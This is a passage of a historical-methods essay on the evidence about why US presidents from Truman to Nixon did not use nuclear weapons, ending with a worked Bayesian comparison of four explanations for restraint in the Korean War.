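Leaders can hide their intentions in private too. A bluff is safer if the president's own staff don't know he is bluffing, because then they can't leak it. According to Harvard Magazine's *Evan Thomas's biography of President Eisenhower* (2012), Eisenhower stayed vague about his nuclear intentions even in his most private meetings. His closest adviser, General Andrew Goodpaster, guessed that he would never use the weapons, but others were not so sure. Since even Goodpaster had to guess, a historian working from the minutes of the same meetings should be cautious about claiming to know what Eisenhower intended.

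### Eisenhower's bullet

Early in 1955 China was threatening Quemoy and Matsu, small islands held by the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan. On 15 March Dulles told journalists that the United States would probably use tactical nuclear weapons in any major military clash, but he would not say whether that included a fight for the islands (The Charlotte News, 1955). A CBS correspondent asked Eisenhower about this the next day. In his answer, partly reproduced in *President Eisenhower's Rational For Using Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Eisenhower first declined to predict the conditions of any particular war. He then said that against strictly military targets he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

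People usually quote the end of that sentence without the beginning. Ira Chernus, for example, in History News Network's *Ambrose on Eisenhower*, cites the bullet comparison as proof that Eisenhower was ready to use nuclear weapons whenever and wherever he thought it necessary. But the full sentence covers only military targets, which leaves out cities. Eisenhower could therefore have objected strongly to killing civilians while rejecting a rule against the weapon itself.

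A record from six days earlier shows what the speakers wanted. On 10 March, Eisenhower chaired a meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main committee on foreign and military policy. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 240th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Dulles called for urgent steps to create "a better public climate for the use of ...". He thought that only atomic weapons would be effective against Chinese airfields, railways and gun positions, and that the United States might need them within a month or two. He said he had already raised the subject in a recent speech, at the president's suggestion.

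So the bullet remark was probably part of a campaign to prepare the public, as well as a warning to Beijing. It is poor evidence of what Eisenhower would have done over Quemoy, because he would have said it whether he meant to strike or only wanted China to think he did. However, the remark exposed him to political attack. In April Senator Mike Mansfield called the two men's statements a "dangerous new doctrine" that might lead to national suicide, according to *USE OF ATOM WEAPONS*, a press report from the time on Papers Past.

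The following week Joseph Harsch of the Christian Science Monitor read the remark back to Eisenhower and pointed out that on 12 January the president had said he could not conceive of the atomic bomb as a police weapon. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1955), Eisenhower replied that police restore order whereas armies fight to force a decision, and that in a war a large explosion was as acceptable as a small one if it could be limited to military use. Then he asked what would be left after an indiscriminate atomic war, and called the concept "too horrible for man to endure and to practice". When Harsch asked whether he would use atomic weapons over Quemoy and Matsu, Eisenhower said he could not answer in advance, and that every war astonishes the people who fight it.

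Airminded's *Abolishing the Taboo*, a review of a book by Brian Madison Jones on Eisenhower's nuclear policy, quotes the lines about the large explosion and the horror of atomic war as statements made a week apart, and raises the possibility that the president was muddled. In the transcript, the lines are a few sentences apart in the same reply. They are less contradictory when read together, because Eisenhower was distinguishing a limited strike on soldiers from a war that destroyed whole societies, as many strategists of the time did.

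He may also have been confusing people on purpose. In his memoir *Mandate for Change*, Eisenhower says that his press secretary passed on a plea from the State Department not to discuss the islands at that conference, and he replied, "I'll just confuse them." The story fits the transcript well, but Eisenhower published it eight years later and wanted to look cleverer than his critics thought he was.

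The setting also affected his words. The White House allowed reporters to quote nearly all of what he said on 23 March but released none of the 12 January conference for direct quotation, so the milder "police weapon" remark was less useful as a signal. *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*, a chapter of popular history, reports that in early March Eisenhower agreed with Dulles that defending the islands would require atomic weapons. If that is right, he was saying much the same in private as in public, and to the man who would have to act on it, which counts somewhat against a pure bluff.

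I think all this would be hard to explain if he had felt a strong personal taboo, since he would then have been unlikely to help his secretary of state erode it.

The campaign also implies that both men expected the public to resist.

### "You boys must be crazy"

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the spring of 1954, when Communist forces were besieging the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, supposedly raised the use of atomic bombs. Eisenhower supposedly answered, "You boys must be crazy", and said that the United States could not use "those awful things" on Asians twice in less than ten years. If he said it, he objected on moral grounds in private, to an aide who had nothing to gain from hearing it.

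Chernus traced the quotation to page 184 of the second volume of Stephen Ambrose's biography of Eisenhower. He searched the published literature and the Eisenhower Library but found no second source for the remark and no similar statement by Eisenhower.

Ambrose said he had interviewed Eisenhower extensively over several years. The library's records confirm three meetings, and Rives found that Ambrose was not alone with Eisenhower at any of them. The first, in December 1964, lasted 35 minutes. The second was a photography session. The third, in October 1967, lasted an hour or a little more, and Ambrose had asked for it to discuss the Second World War. The two also spoke by telephone in August 1966 about an article on the capture of Berlin.

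These doubts apply to the quotation only if it came from an interview. Ambrose cites interviews for Eisenhower's views on Dien Bien Phu, but Chernus doesn't give the note for this sentence. If the note cites an interview, the quotation depends on the word of Ambrose, who exaggerated his access to Eisenhower. If it cites a document, somebody should be able to produce it. Even a genuine interview would be weaker evidence than it looks, because Eisenhower would have been recalling his own words at least ten years later, while defending his reputation.

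A conversation in the same week is much better recorded. On 30 April 1954 Cutler briefed Eisenhower and Vice President Nixon on the planners' questions about "new weapons", the official euphemism for nuclear weapons, and wrote down their opinions for the State Department. Cutler (1954), in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs*, records no moral objection. He reports that they thought an atomic bomb was very unlikely to be effective in the jungle around Dien Bien Phu, and that ordinary bombs and napalm would work better. They also thought that Washington might tell the French that "we might give them a few".

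Nixon remembered the meeting differently. In his memoir, which the memorandum's editors quote in a footnote, Eisenhower said that the United States could not use the bomb "unilaterally" and need not mention it to allies before they had agreed on joint action. Cutler's account supports the utility explanation, while Nixon's supports the opinion explanation, or perhaps deterrence, since a country that acts alone also faces the consequences alone. Cutler's account deserves more weight because he wrote it at once, for a colleague who had to act on it. But he combined two men's views in one list, so we can't be sure which of them doubted the bomb's usefulness.

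Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, later claimed that the Americans had offered him atomic weapons, but Chernus says there is no evidence for this. Cutler's memorandum shows that the president and vice president had discussed making such an offer, though it doesn't prove that anyone made one.

Eisenhower may still have called his advisers crazy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* lists an off-the-record meeting on 28 April with the acting secretary of state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Cutler, and no record of it has been found. He had also expressed a similar sentiment before. According to a diary described in History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings*, he said a few months after Hiroshima, when he had no presidency to defend, that he had hoped the war might end without the bomb. But regretting the bombing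 of Japan is different from refusing to bomb soldiers in a jungle nine years later. The "crazy" remark remains unsupported, so it is not good evidence that a taboo prevented the use of nuclear weapons at Dien Bien Phu.

### McNamara and Rusk look back

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983 that he had advised both presidents, in long private conversations, never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. He believed that they had accepted the advice. By then McNamara was campaigning for NATO to renounce first use, and the claim helped his campaign by suggesting that two presidents had agreed with him. Both presidents were dead, and he mentioned no witness or memo that could confirm his account.

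In a White House recording from 9 May 1963, however, Kennedy and his advisers discussed whether to promise to defend India against China, which had defeated it in a border war the previous autumn. McNamara told the president that a large Chinese attack would require the United States to use nuclear weapons, and that this was preferable to sending large numbers of American soldiers. He was describing first use against a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

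The recording and McNamara's later account can be reconciled in two ways. He may have given his advice later in 1963. Or he may have been trying to talk Kennedy out of the promise by showing him what it could require, as officials often do when they oppose something without saying so. The second possibility would explain why he brought up nuclear weapons but not why he called them the better option. The recording is the stronger evidence of McNamara's position in May 1963, because it captured his words twenty years before he had a campaign to support. But it doesn't show that he would have recommended a strike if China had attacked.

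On the same tape, George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned that relying on nuclear weapons in the Far East would revive the charge that Americans were willing to use them against Asians. His warning resembles the remark Ambrose attributed to Eisenhower, but Ball was talking about what other people would think.

Dean Rusk's recollection of Truman has a simpler weakness, which is that other evidence contradicts it. Rusk said years afterwards that Truman had never thought about using nuclear weapons. Records show Truman's advisers discussing it repeatedly during the Korean War, though they don't establish what Truman himself thought. But Truman told reporters in November 1950 that the use of the bomb had always been under active consideration, and Rusk also recalled him refusing to use it on the Yalu dam, which he couldn't have done without thinking about it.

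Rusk may have meant that Truman never came close to using nuclear weapons. He could reasonably have formed that impression, but he could not have known that the thought never occurred to Truman. His memory is evidence of how Truman seemed to a loyal subordinate, and a researcher needs other sources to establish what Truman considered.

### Nixon on tape

Tapes don't rely on anyone's memory, but the speakers may still have shaped what they said for their listeners. On 25 April 1972, during a large North Vietnamese offensive, Nixon and Kissinger discussed bombing the dikes that held back North Vietnam's rivers. Kissinger estimated that this would drown about 200,000 people. Nixon said he would rather use the nuclear bomb. Kissinger replied that this would be too much, and Nixon asked whether the bomb bothered him and told him to "think big".

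Nixon knew about the recording system, but Kissinger, the only listener, did not. Nixon wanted bolder military options from Kissinger, whom he thought too cautious, and he liked to sound ruthless. He had also told Haldeman, according to Haldeman's memoir, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. No order or target study followed from the April conversation, and in May Nixon chose to mine North Vietnam's harbours and bomb the country with conventional weapons.

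The tape is therefore weak evidence that Nixon intended a nuclear strike, but stronger evidence about his attitude, because he proposed one without apparent embarrassment. That fits Tannenwald's view that any taboo restraining Nixon was one that other people held. The tape fits badly with his 1985 statement to Time magazine that he had rejected both the nuclear option and bombing the dikes because the targets were not military. He may have reached that view at some point, but on the tape he compared the two options without objecting that the targets were not military.

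Kissinger's side of the conversation is harder to interpret. In another exchange that spring, Nixon accused him of caring too much about civilians and said that he himself didn't care about them. Kissinger answered that he didn't want the world to mobilise against Nixon "as a butcher". Taken literally, this is the opinion explanation, but an adviser with a moral objection would also have been wise to talk about Nixon's reputation after hearing that. Kissinger's answer therefore doesn't show whether he had a moral objection or was worried only about politics.

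### Moral objection in military language

In the summer of 1966, four scientists from JASON, a group of academics who advise the Pentagon, studied what tactical nuclear weapons could do for the United States in Vietnam. One was the physicist Freeman Dyson. Their report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, argued almost entirely in military terms. Nuclear weapons would destroy some targets, such as bridges and airfields, but the enemy's forces were scattered through forests and hard to find. American troops depended on a few large bases and ports, so they would have far more to lose if the Soviet Union or China gave nuclear weapons to the guerrillas.

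Dyson later explained why he and his colleagues had written it. At a party, he had heard a senior military man suggest that it might be a good idea to throw in a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the other side guessing. Dyson was alarmed, and the group set out to show the Pentagon that this was a bad idea. They chose arguments they expected military readers to accept.

A historian who had only the report would count it as evidence for the utility and deterrence explanations. Dyson's account shows that some of the motive for writing it was alarm. That is not quite the same as moral objection, because a person can dread a nuclear war without thinking that every nuclear explosion is wrong.

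To test from the report alone whether the military argument was a cover for other reasons, a researcher could check whether the doubtful assumptions all favour the same conclusion. The most important one here is that Moscow or Beijing would give nuclear weapons to guerrillas, which would have been an extraordinary risk for either. She could also check whether the authors name any situation in which they would recommend a strike, since people who are worried only about usefulness can usually think of one. Their admission that the bomb would work against some targets is some evidence that the military argument was sincere. An analysis can be honest even if its authors strongly wished for a particular answer, and the American bases were vulnerable whatever the authors felt about the bomb.

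The report also shows why a writer's motives should be considered separately from a reader's. A general who read it and dropped the idea out of concern for the bases would have held back for military reasons, even if the scientists who persuaded him were appalled by the weapon. There is little sign that the report changed any decision, so it can't support a claim about why the United States held back in Vietnam, but it does show the risk of sorting documents by their vocabulary.

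### Is talk of a taboo cheap?

Leaders can also use moral language without a moral motive. A leader can call nuclear use "unthinkable" without giving anything up, and may win some credit for saying it. Tannenwald anticipates that readers will suspect "empty rhetoric". Part of her answer is that the evidence includes treaties and costly changes in policy as well as what people say. For example, the American army and marines gave up their nuclear weapons, and governments paid for conventional alternatives.

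Her other answer is that officials who wanted to be rid of the taboo also reported it. Dulles told the National Security Council in 1957 that he accepted "the ultimate inevitability" of tactical nuclear weapons becoming conventional. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use once people could get hold of them. When such officials complain that they can't use the bomb, they are probably constrained by something other than their own consciences.

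This is a good reply, and the meeting of 10 March 1955 is a fair test of it. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Dulles warned that "a negative public opinion" might one day inhibit the United States from using atomic weapons, which would force it to build two sets of forces, one conventional and one nuclear. He plainly disliked the prospect, but it was only a possibility, and he had a reason to exaggerate it because he was arguing for a publicity campaign. His complaint therefore deserves a lower ratio than the 6 in the invented example, but a higher one than the same words would deserve from someone who welcomed the restraint.

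Dulles's complaints show that he believed other people objected to nuclear use and that their objection would have consequences. They don't show that he shared the objection, and everything else he said suggests that he didn't. Similarly, a driver who complains about the speed limit believes that there is one, and perhaps that the police enforce it, but needn't think that driving fast is wrong. The complaints also don't show that Dulles was right about other people or their reasons.

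Tannenwald similarly thinks that leaders' use of the word "taboo" reveals how they saw the world. It probably does show that they saw a barrier. To show that a leader personally felt it, a researcher needs a case where the leader held back although he expected no outcry, or where he voiced his objection to someone who would think less of him for it. The "crazy" remark would be good evidence of this kind if it had a better source.

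### Whether motives can be recovered at all

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson would consider much of this effort wasted. In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), they argue that scholars can't observe what people think and so can't tell sincere moral belief from calculation. They propose studying public argument instead. One side can win through "rhetorical coercion", which means leaving its opponents without a reply the audience would accept, whether or not anyone's mind changes. Their main example is the Druze minority in Israel, who pressed for equal treatment by citing their army service, an argument that Jewish politicians found hard to reject in public.

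The approach suits part of the nuclear record. In 1955 Dulles lacked a publicly acceptable way to say that atomic weapons were ordinary, and researchers can study how he tried to find one without knowing his private feelings. It may well be impossible to establish what Eisenhower privately thought about Quemoy, as Krebs and Jackson would expect.

Officials made most decisions about nuclear use in secret. Westmoreland's planning for Khe Sanh stopped before any real public debate about it, and the government kept Cutler's talk with Eisenhower secret for decades. A method that examines only public argument would explain little about either case, unless the officials involved were anticipating the public argument that would follow.

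Krebs and Jackson also set the standard too high. A researcher doesn't need certainty about a motive, only evidence that is more likely under one motive than another, and such evidence exists. For example, the 1963 recording of McNamara makes it less likely that he opposed all first use at the time, though it doesn't prove what he thought. Motive also matters for predicting what leaders will do, because leaders who make identical public speeches may act differently once they can act in secret.

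### Checking the citations

All of this depends on scholars reporting their sources accurately, which was at issue in a dispute about Charles de Gaulle, the French president. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998) and later articles, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that de Gaulle's policy towards the European Community had less to do with French grandeur than with selling French grain. De Gaulle talked constantly about grandeur, so the argument relied on showing that he and his ministers said something different in private. Moravcsik stressed that he preferred "hard" primary sources, such as records of confidential discussions, to speeches and newspaper commentary.

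Robert Lieshout, Mathieu Segers and Anna van der Vleuten looked up Andrew Moravcsik's citations and published the results in the Journal of Cold War Studies in 2004. They reported that many of the sources were softer than he had claimed, and that a number of the passages, read in context, did not support his argument or contradicted it. Readers who had accepted the argument because of its long footnotes therefore had less reason to do so than they thought, although the findings don't prove that de Gaulle cared more about grandeur than grain.

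Moravcsik later became a leading advocate of "active citation", in which a scholar links each disputed claim to a source passage and adds a note explaining how the passage supports it. The practice would help with nuclear history, where books repeat the same few quotations. Ambrose's biography had been in print for about 25 years before Rives compared Ambrose's stories with Eisenhower's own records, and Rives did so only because he needed documents for a display table.

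## Weighing the evidence in one case, Korea 1950 to 1953

Korea is a good case for trying these methods together because two presidents considered using nuclear weapons there and their advisers argued about it in writing.

### Truman and his advisers, 1950 and 1951

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By November American and allied troops had pushed the North Korean army back almost to the Chinese border, and China sent in large forces. On 28 November MacArthur announced that he faced an "entirely new war" against 200,000 enemy soldiers, according to a note in the Truman Library (1950) transcript of the president's press conference two days later.

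State Department officials had started writing about the bomb before the news got that bad. Paul Nitze, the director of policy planning, discussed it in a memo of 4 November. On 8 November an official in the department's Far Eastern bureau wrote the warning quoted earlier, that an atomic attack would outrage world opinion far more than a conventional one with the same military results. He added that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

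The Joint Chiefs were also reluctant. Tannenwald's account of their reasons draws partly on their official history, Schnabel and Watson's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1998). They thought the stockpile was too small to risk in Asia when Europe might need it, and they saw few useful targets in Korea. They also feared that the bomb might not prove decisive, which would make enemies elsewhere less afraid of it. This last reason is hard to assign to one explanation because it combines doubt about the bomb's military value with worry about deterring the Soviet Union. At the end of November the Chiefs advised against nuclear use except under the most compelling military circumstances, and this time they also cited world opinion and the risk of escalation.

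Whether there were targets depended partly on what the army knew at the time. In March 1951, the Johns Hopkins researchers told MacArthur that there were many large targets. They worked through an example in an annex, now available online as Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues (2012). Intelligence sources had placed the Chinese 66th Army, with three divisions, in and around the village of Taechon on 25 November 1950. The researchers judged that one bomb exploded in the air that night could have destroyed it as a functioning army. But they also rated the intelligence low, so a pilot might have bombed empty hills. The example partly supports both General Gavin, who complained about missed targets, and the Chiefs, who doubted that they could find any.

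On 30 November Truman gave reporters the impression that he was actively considering using the bomb, and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, hurried to Washington. Their communiqué said that Truman hoped world conditions would never call for the bomb and that he wished to keep Attlee informed, but Attlee did not get a veto. *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), a paper by Canada's Department of External Affairs, warned that using the bomb would endanger the Atlantic alliance and waste the ultimate strategic weapon on an area of secondary importance. State Department files record another warning, that Asians would see an atomic attack on China as an act of the white race against the coloured races. The American who heard it replied that other weapons were terrible too.

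In November 1951, a majority of Americans supported using the bomb in Korea, according to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*. So if public opinion restrained Truman, it was probably mostly foreign opinion.

In April 1951 Ridgway, who had taken over from MacArthur, received conditional authority to use atomic weapons in response to a major air attack from outside Korea. That month Truman also transferred nine atomic bombs from civilian to military custody and sent them across the Pacific. It isn't clear how far Ridgway could have acted alone. The State Department's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952) repeats the standing rule that the president decides whether to use atomic weapons in war. Ridgway may have had permission to strike, or Washington may only have agreed in principle to approve a strike if he asked.

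### Eisenhower's council in 1953

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with the war at a stalemate. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on 11 February he suggested using tactical atomic weapons on the Kaesong area, which he called a good target. General Mark Clark, then the commander in Korea, had reported that this zone of about 28 square miles, off limits since the truce talks, was packed with enemy troops and supplies. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise to mention atomic weapons to the allies yet. Dulles raised "the moral problem" and the Soviet success in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and said the United States should try to break down "this false distinction". Eisenhower remarked that allies who objected might be asked to supply three or more divisions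 instead. He then ruled out discussing weapons with them.

At the same meeting, Eisenhower refused Clark's request for authority to bomb airfields in Manchuria if Clark believed an air attack was imminent. Eisenhower said the orders of April 1951, which covered an actual attack, were enough. He was willing to talk about atomic weapons but did not want a general in the field to widen the war on a guess that an attack was coming.

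The most revealing discussion took place in late March between State Department officials and the Chiefs. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records that General J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, was very sceptical about using atomic weapons on the battlefield. The enemy was dug in along a 150-mile front, and tests the week before had shown that well dug-in men could survive very close to an explosion. But the American ports at Pusan and Inchon were ideal targets for a Soviet bomb. General Vandenberg hoped that any atomic weapons would be used on the bases in Manchuria, where he thought they would work.

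Nitze told the Chiefs that a group of civilian consultants had asked him why the State Department objected to using the bomb. He had answered that there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using it and that the question was whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. He said that an ineffective bomb might lower the value of the whole stockpile, that the allies would object, especially if the bomb failed, and that the Soviet Union might retaliate in kind. His answer covered utility, opinion and deterrence but not morality, although in a private letter of July 1954 he called nuclear weapons "offensive to all morality". He may have left his moral view out of the discussion because he thought it would have no influence there, or he may have held it without letting it decide policy.

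The consultants met the council on 31 March. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets, but thought using the bomb would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and let American forces advance to the narrow waist of the peninsula. Deane Malott, one of the consultants, wanted to use "a couple of atomic weapons". Eisenhower said that perhaps they should, but that the effect would be very serious on the allies, who expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. He and Dulles then agreed that "somehow or other the tabu" around atomic weapons had to be destroyed.

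Dulles's remark that world opinion made the bomb unusable comes from this meeting. The published minutes break off just after it, leaving out a clause that the government kept secret until December 1996, in which he complained about spending "such vast sums" on weapons the country could not use. The fuller minutes (National Security Council, 1953) show an all-day discussion of how to cut spending on defence and foreign aid, which helps to explain the complaint. A secretary of state who wanted to keep expensive weapons had good reason to resent whatever made them useless.

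Eisenhower raised the use of atomic weapons again in May. On 6 May, according to the State Department's minutes, Bradley doubted that certain enemy airfields would be useful atomic targets. Later that month Eisenhower asked whether a bomb that penetrated the ground would work against dugouts. General Hull said that tests in Nevada had produced something like an earthquake, but there was some doubt whether the destruction would justify using such weapons. According to the State Department record, Eisenhower still thought atomic weapons might be "cheaper, dollar-wise" than continuing to shell and bomb the hills with conventional ones.

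On 20 May the Chiefs presented a plan to attack outside Korea if the talks failed. Collins proposed to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Eisenhower's "one great anxiety", that the Soviet air force might attack Japan's nearly defenceless cities. He wanted to begin quietly preparing the allies for the idea of attacking outside Korea. Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, thought a quick victory would do much to win them over. The council agreed to adopt the plan "as a general guide" if circumstances required a larger effort, and put off further discussion until other studies were finished.

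The minutes of a meeting on 28 April make it less likely that Eisenhower was bluffing his own staff when he talked about atomic weapons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 141st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he suggested sending skeleton units to Korea to make it look as if American forces were growing, and spreading false reports about them. He was evidently willing to discuss deception openly in the council, yet the minutes of the atomic discussions contain no similar suggestion that the talk was for show.

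China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks after the May meeting, so Eisenhower never had to decide. The allies' attitude had not softened by December. After a conference in Bermuda that month, Dulles told the council that the British and French had shown "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists restarted the Korean War, according to the State Department. Also that month, Bowie (1953) told Dulles in *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* that the department could not usefully assess the political effects of the Chiefs' latest plan for Korea until it understood the military side better.

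### How scholars read these decisions

Tannenwald sees a taboo emerging during the war. She thinks political and moral concerns may have been critical in 1950 and considers Truman's revulsion after Hiroshima an important cause. For Eisenhower and Dulles, in her view, the taboo was mostly a constraint that other people imposed. It prevented casual use of the bomb and "bought time for other things to happen", such as the truce.

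Much of this fits the minutes. But she also writes that Eisenhower and Dulles appeared far more concerned about the taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. That describes the February and March meetings fairly, but not the one on 20 May, the only meeting in this group where the council had a detailed plan in front of it. At that meeting Eisenhower called Soviet intervention his "only real worry". He talked about winning over the allies, but neither he nor Collins had an answer to a Soviet air raid on Japan. They also calmly considered a plan that opened with mustard gas, which suggests little moral inhibition.

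Other scholars put more weight on material reasons. Valentine thinks officials could not find a decisive use for the bomb. Tannenwald cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis for a list of practical obstacles, such as a shortage of bombs and of aircraft to deliver them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg stresses the balance of power. In late 1950 American leaders thought they were badly prepared for a general war and did not want to provoke one. By 1953 rearmament had made them more confident and more willing to escalate.

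Trachtenberg's reading explains why American policy became more aggressive as the war went on, which a growing taboo does not. Truman's advisers mostly looked for reasons not to use the bomb, while Eisenhower's council adopted a plan that required using it. However, by then the presidency had changed hands, the stockpile had grown several times over, and small atomic weapons had become available. With only one war to study, nobody can separate the effects of these changes.

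In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that Truman was much more hostile to the bomb than his reputation suggests. In Wellerstein's account, Truman had not properly understood before Hiroshima that the target was a city full of civilians. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman barred further atomic attacks without his express approval. According to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, he told the cabinet that day that wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he disliked killing "all those kids".

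Truman said something similar in July 1948, when the armed forces wanted custody of the bombs. David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that Truman refused to think of the bomb as a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. According to the diary, Truman also said that the country must treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Both diarists wrote at the time, before Truman had any conduct in Korea to defend, so their diaries are much better evidence than the later recollections of Truman or Dean Rusk.

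The two diaries do not show that Truman's aversion to the atomic bomb decided whether he used it in 1950. A president can hate a weapon but hold back because his generals tell him it won't work. Truman's stated reason in both diaries was also the killing of civilians, so we don't know what he would have said about using the bomb against troops such as the 66th Army.

### Turning the explanations into rivals

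Bayes' rule, the multiplication of odds introduced earlier, can combine evidence on all four explanations at once only if no two can both be true. One way to meet this condition starts with defining each explanation as the claim that one reason was sufficient by itself. The utility explanation, for example, would be that doubts about the weapon's military value would have stopped Truman even if he had feared neither retaliation nor outcry and had no objection of his own. Because two reasons could each have been sufficient, we also have to assume that exactly one was.

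This distorts the case, because several reasons may have added up to a refusal although none would have been enough alone. Nitze combined reasons this way when he said the allies would object more if the bomb failed, since his doubts about its effect made him worry more about opinion. Or Truman may have had two reasons, each enough on its own to stop him.

The definition is especially unfair to the taboo. Tannenwald calls the taboo essential to the overall pattern of non-use, but she doesn't say it would have been enough in Korea. She also thinks some material obstacles, such as the army's lack of readiness, may have had a moral cause, and the calculation below counts those under utility. A low figure for the taboo is therefore evidence against a stronger claim than hers.

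The calculation covers only Truman's decisions in 1950 and 1951. Eisenhower had a larger nuclear stockpile, and including evidence about him would assume that both presidents held back for the same reason.

### The calculation

We start by giving each of the four explanations a probability of 25 percent. Then we ask how probable each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true. We invented all twelve likelihoods in the table.

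| | Utility | Deterrence | Opinion | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiefs' memo on stockpile, targets and the risk of failure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| State Department memo on world opinion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ridgway's conditional authority | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Product of the three figures | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.084 | 0.016 |
| Share of the total (0.198) | 24% | 25% | 42% | 8% |

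The Chiefs' memo gets 0.8 under the utility explanation because, if military doubts had decided the matter, someone would very probably have written them down. It gets 0.4 under opinion and taboo because generals list military reasons whatever the president's own reason is. Deterrence falls in between because the Chiefs wanted to save bombs for Europe partly with the Soviet Union in mind.

The memo on world opinion is most likely to have been written if concern about world opinion kept the United States from using nuclear weapons. It is also fairly likely if a taboo did, because an official who felt that using them was morally wrong might have written about other people's horror rather than his own.

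Ridgway's authority fits deterrence best. If Truman held back to avoid a wider war, he would have less reason to hold back once China had widened it. An absolute taboo would still apply even if China sent bombers, so the figure for the taboo explanation is only 0.1.

We multiply the numbers in each column, then divide each product by the sum of the products, which puts opinion first with 42 percent. The order of the evidence doesn't affect this result, but it does affect how the case looks partway through. After the Chiefs' memo alone, utility leads with 38 percent, so a historian who read the military files first might have stopped there and favored utility.

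### What one changed figure does

The figure of 0.2 for the opinion memo under utility is easy to dispute. It means that if military doubts were decisive, there was only one chance in five that a State Department official would write such a memo. But thinking about foreign opinion was the department's job, and its officials would probably have written about it whether or not the president cared. A reader who accepts this might choose 0.5 instead. That raises utility's product from 0.048 to 0.120 and puts utility ahead, with 44 percent against 31 for opinion.

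The leading explanation changed because of a judgement about how often officials write a certain kind of memo, not because anyone found a new document. Any value above 0.35 for that frequency puts utility ahead. A scholar who said the evidence "favours opinion" would therefore be relying on a guess about how often State Department officials write such memos.

The same argument applies to deterrence. If officials routinely wrote about world opinion, they would have done so even if fear of a wider war was what held them back. Raising the figure for deterrence to 0.5 as well puts deterrence narrowly first. The next table shows this result and some other changes, each made separately to the original figures.

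| Change | Utility | Deterrence | Opinion | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 25% | 42% | 8% |
| Opinion memo at 0.5 under utility | 44% | 19% | 31% | 6% |
| Opinion memo at 0.5 under utility and deterrence | 35% | 36% | 24% | 5% |
| Ridgway's authority at 0.3 under taboo | 21% | 22% | 37% | 21% |
| Taboo starts at 40%, the others at 20% each | 22% | 23% | 39% | 15% |
| Opinion memo counted twice | 11% | 12% | 69% | 8% |

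The fourth row depends on what we mean by a taboo. Ridgway later wrote that using nuclear weapons would be "the ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or for the survival of the homeland. A taboo that allows retaliation fits his orders better, though those orders covered retaliation for an attack with ordinary bombs, and he may not have meant his exception to include that. If we allow an exception of this kind, the taboo's share rises from 8 percent to 21. A critic who defines the taboo as absolute and then finds that it did badly has reached that result partly through the definition.

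Wellerstein's evidence could be a fourth item in the calculation. Suppose Truman's remarks of 1945 and 1948 were twice as likely if a taboo later decided the matter as under any other explanation. The taboo's share would rise to 15 percent, the same as in the fifth row, because doubling a likelihood has the same effect as doubling the starting odds.

### Why two memos may count as one

The last row gives the most lopsided result because it mistakenly counts the same warning twice. The archives hold another memo on the subject, the State Department's *Questions to be Considered Regarding Possible U.S. Use of the Atomic Bomb* (1950), dated 9 November, one day after the memo on world opinion. Suppose it contains the same warning and a researcher enters it as new evidence with the same likelihoods. The opinion explanation would then rise from 42 percent to 69 percent.

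But officials in one department talk to each other, read each other's drafts and answer the same requests from their superiors. Once the first memo exists, a similar one the next day is quite likely whichever explanation is true. If the chance is, say, 0.8 under all four, the second memo multiplies every column by the same number and leaves the explanations' relative probabilities unchanged. Each new document should be weighed by how probable it is given the explanation and everything already counted. A similar warning from somebody who had not seen the first memo would deserve more weight. The Canadian memo of 3 December comes closer to being independent in this way, although by then the alarm over Truman's press conference had given every allied government the same reason to write.

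Dulles's complaints about the special status of atomic weapons have the same problem. He repeated them in February and March 1953 and for years afterwards, so they should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

### The case for explicit weighing

Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, think researchers should sometimes do this arithmetic openly. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), they treat a probability as the degree of belief that is rational given the available information, so two people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. They accept that qualitative research can only approach this ideal, since nobody can list everything a historian knows about the Cold War.

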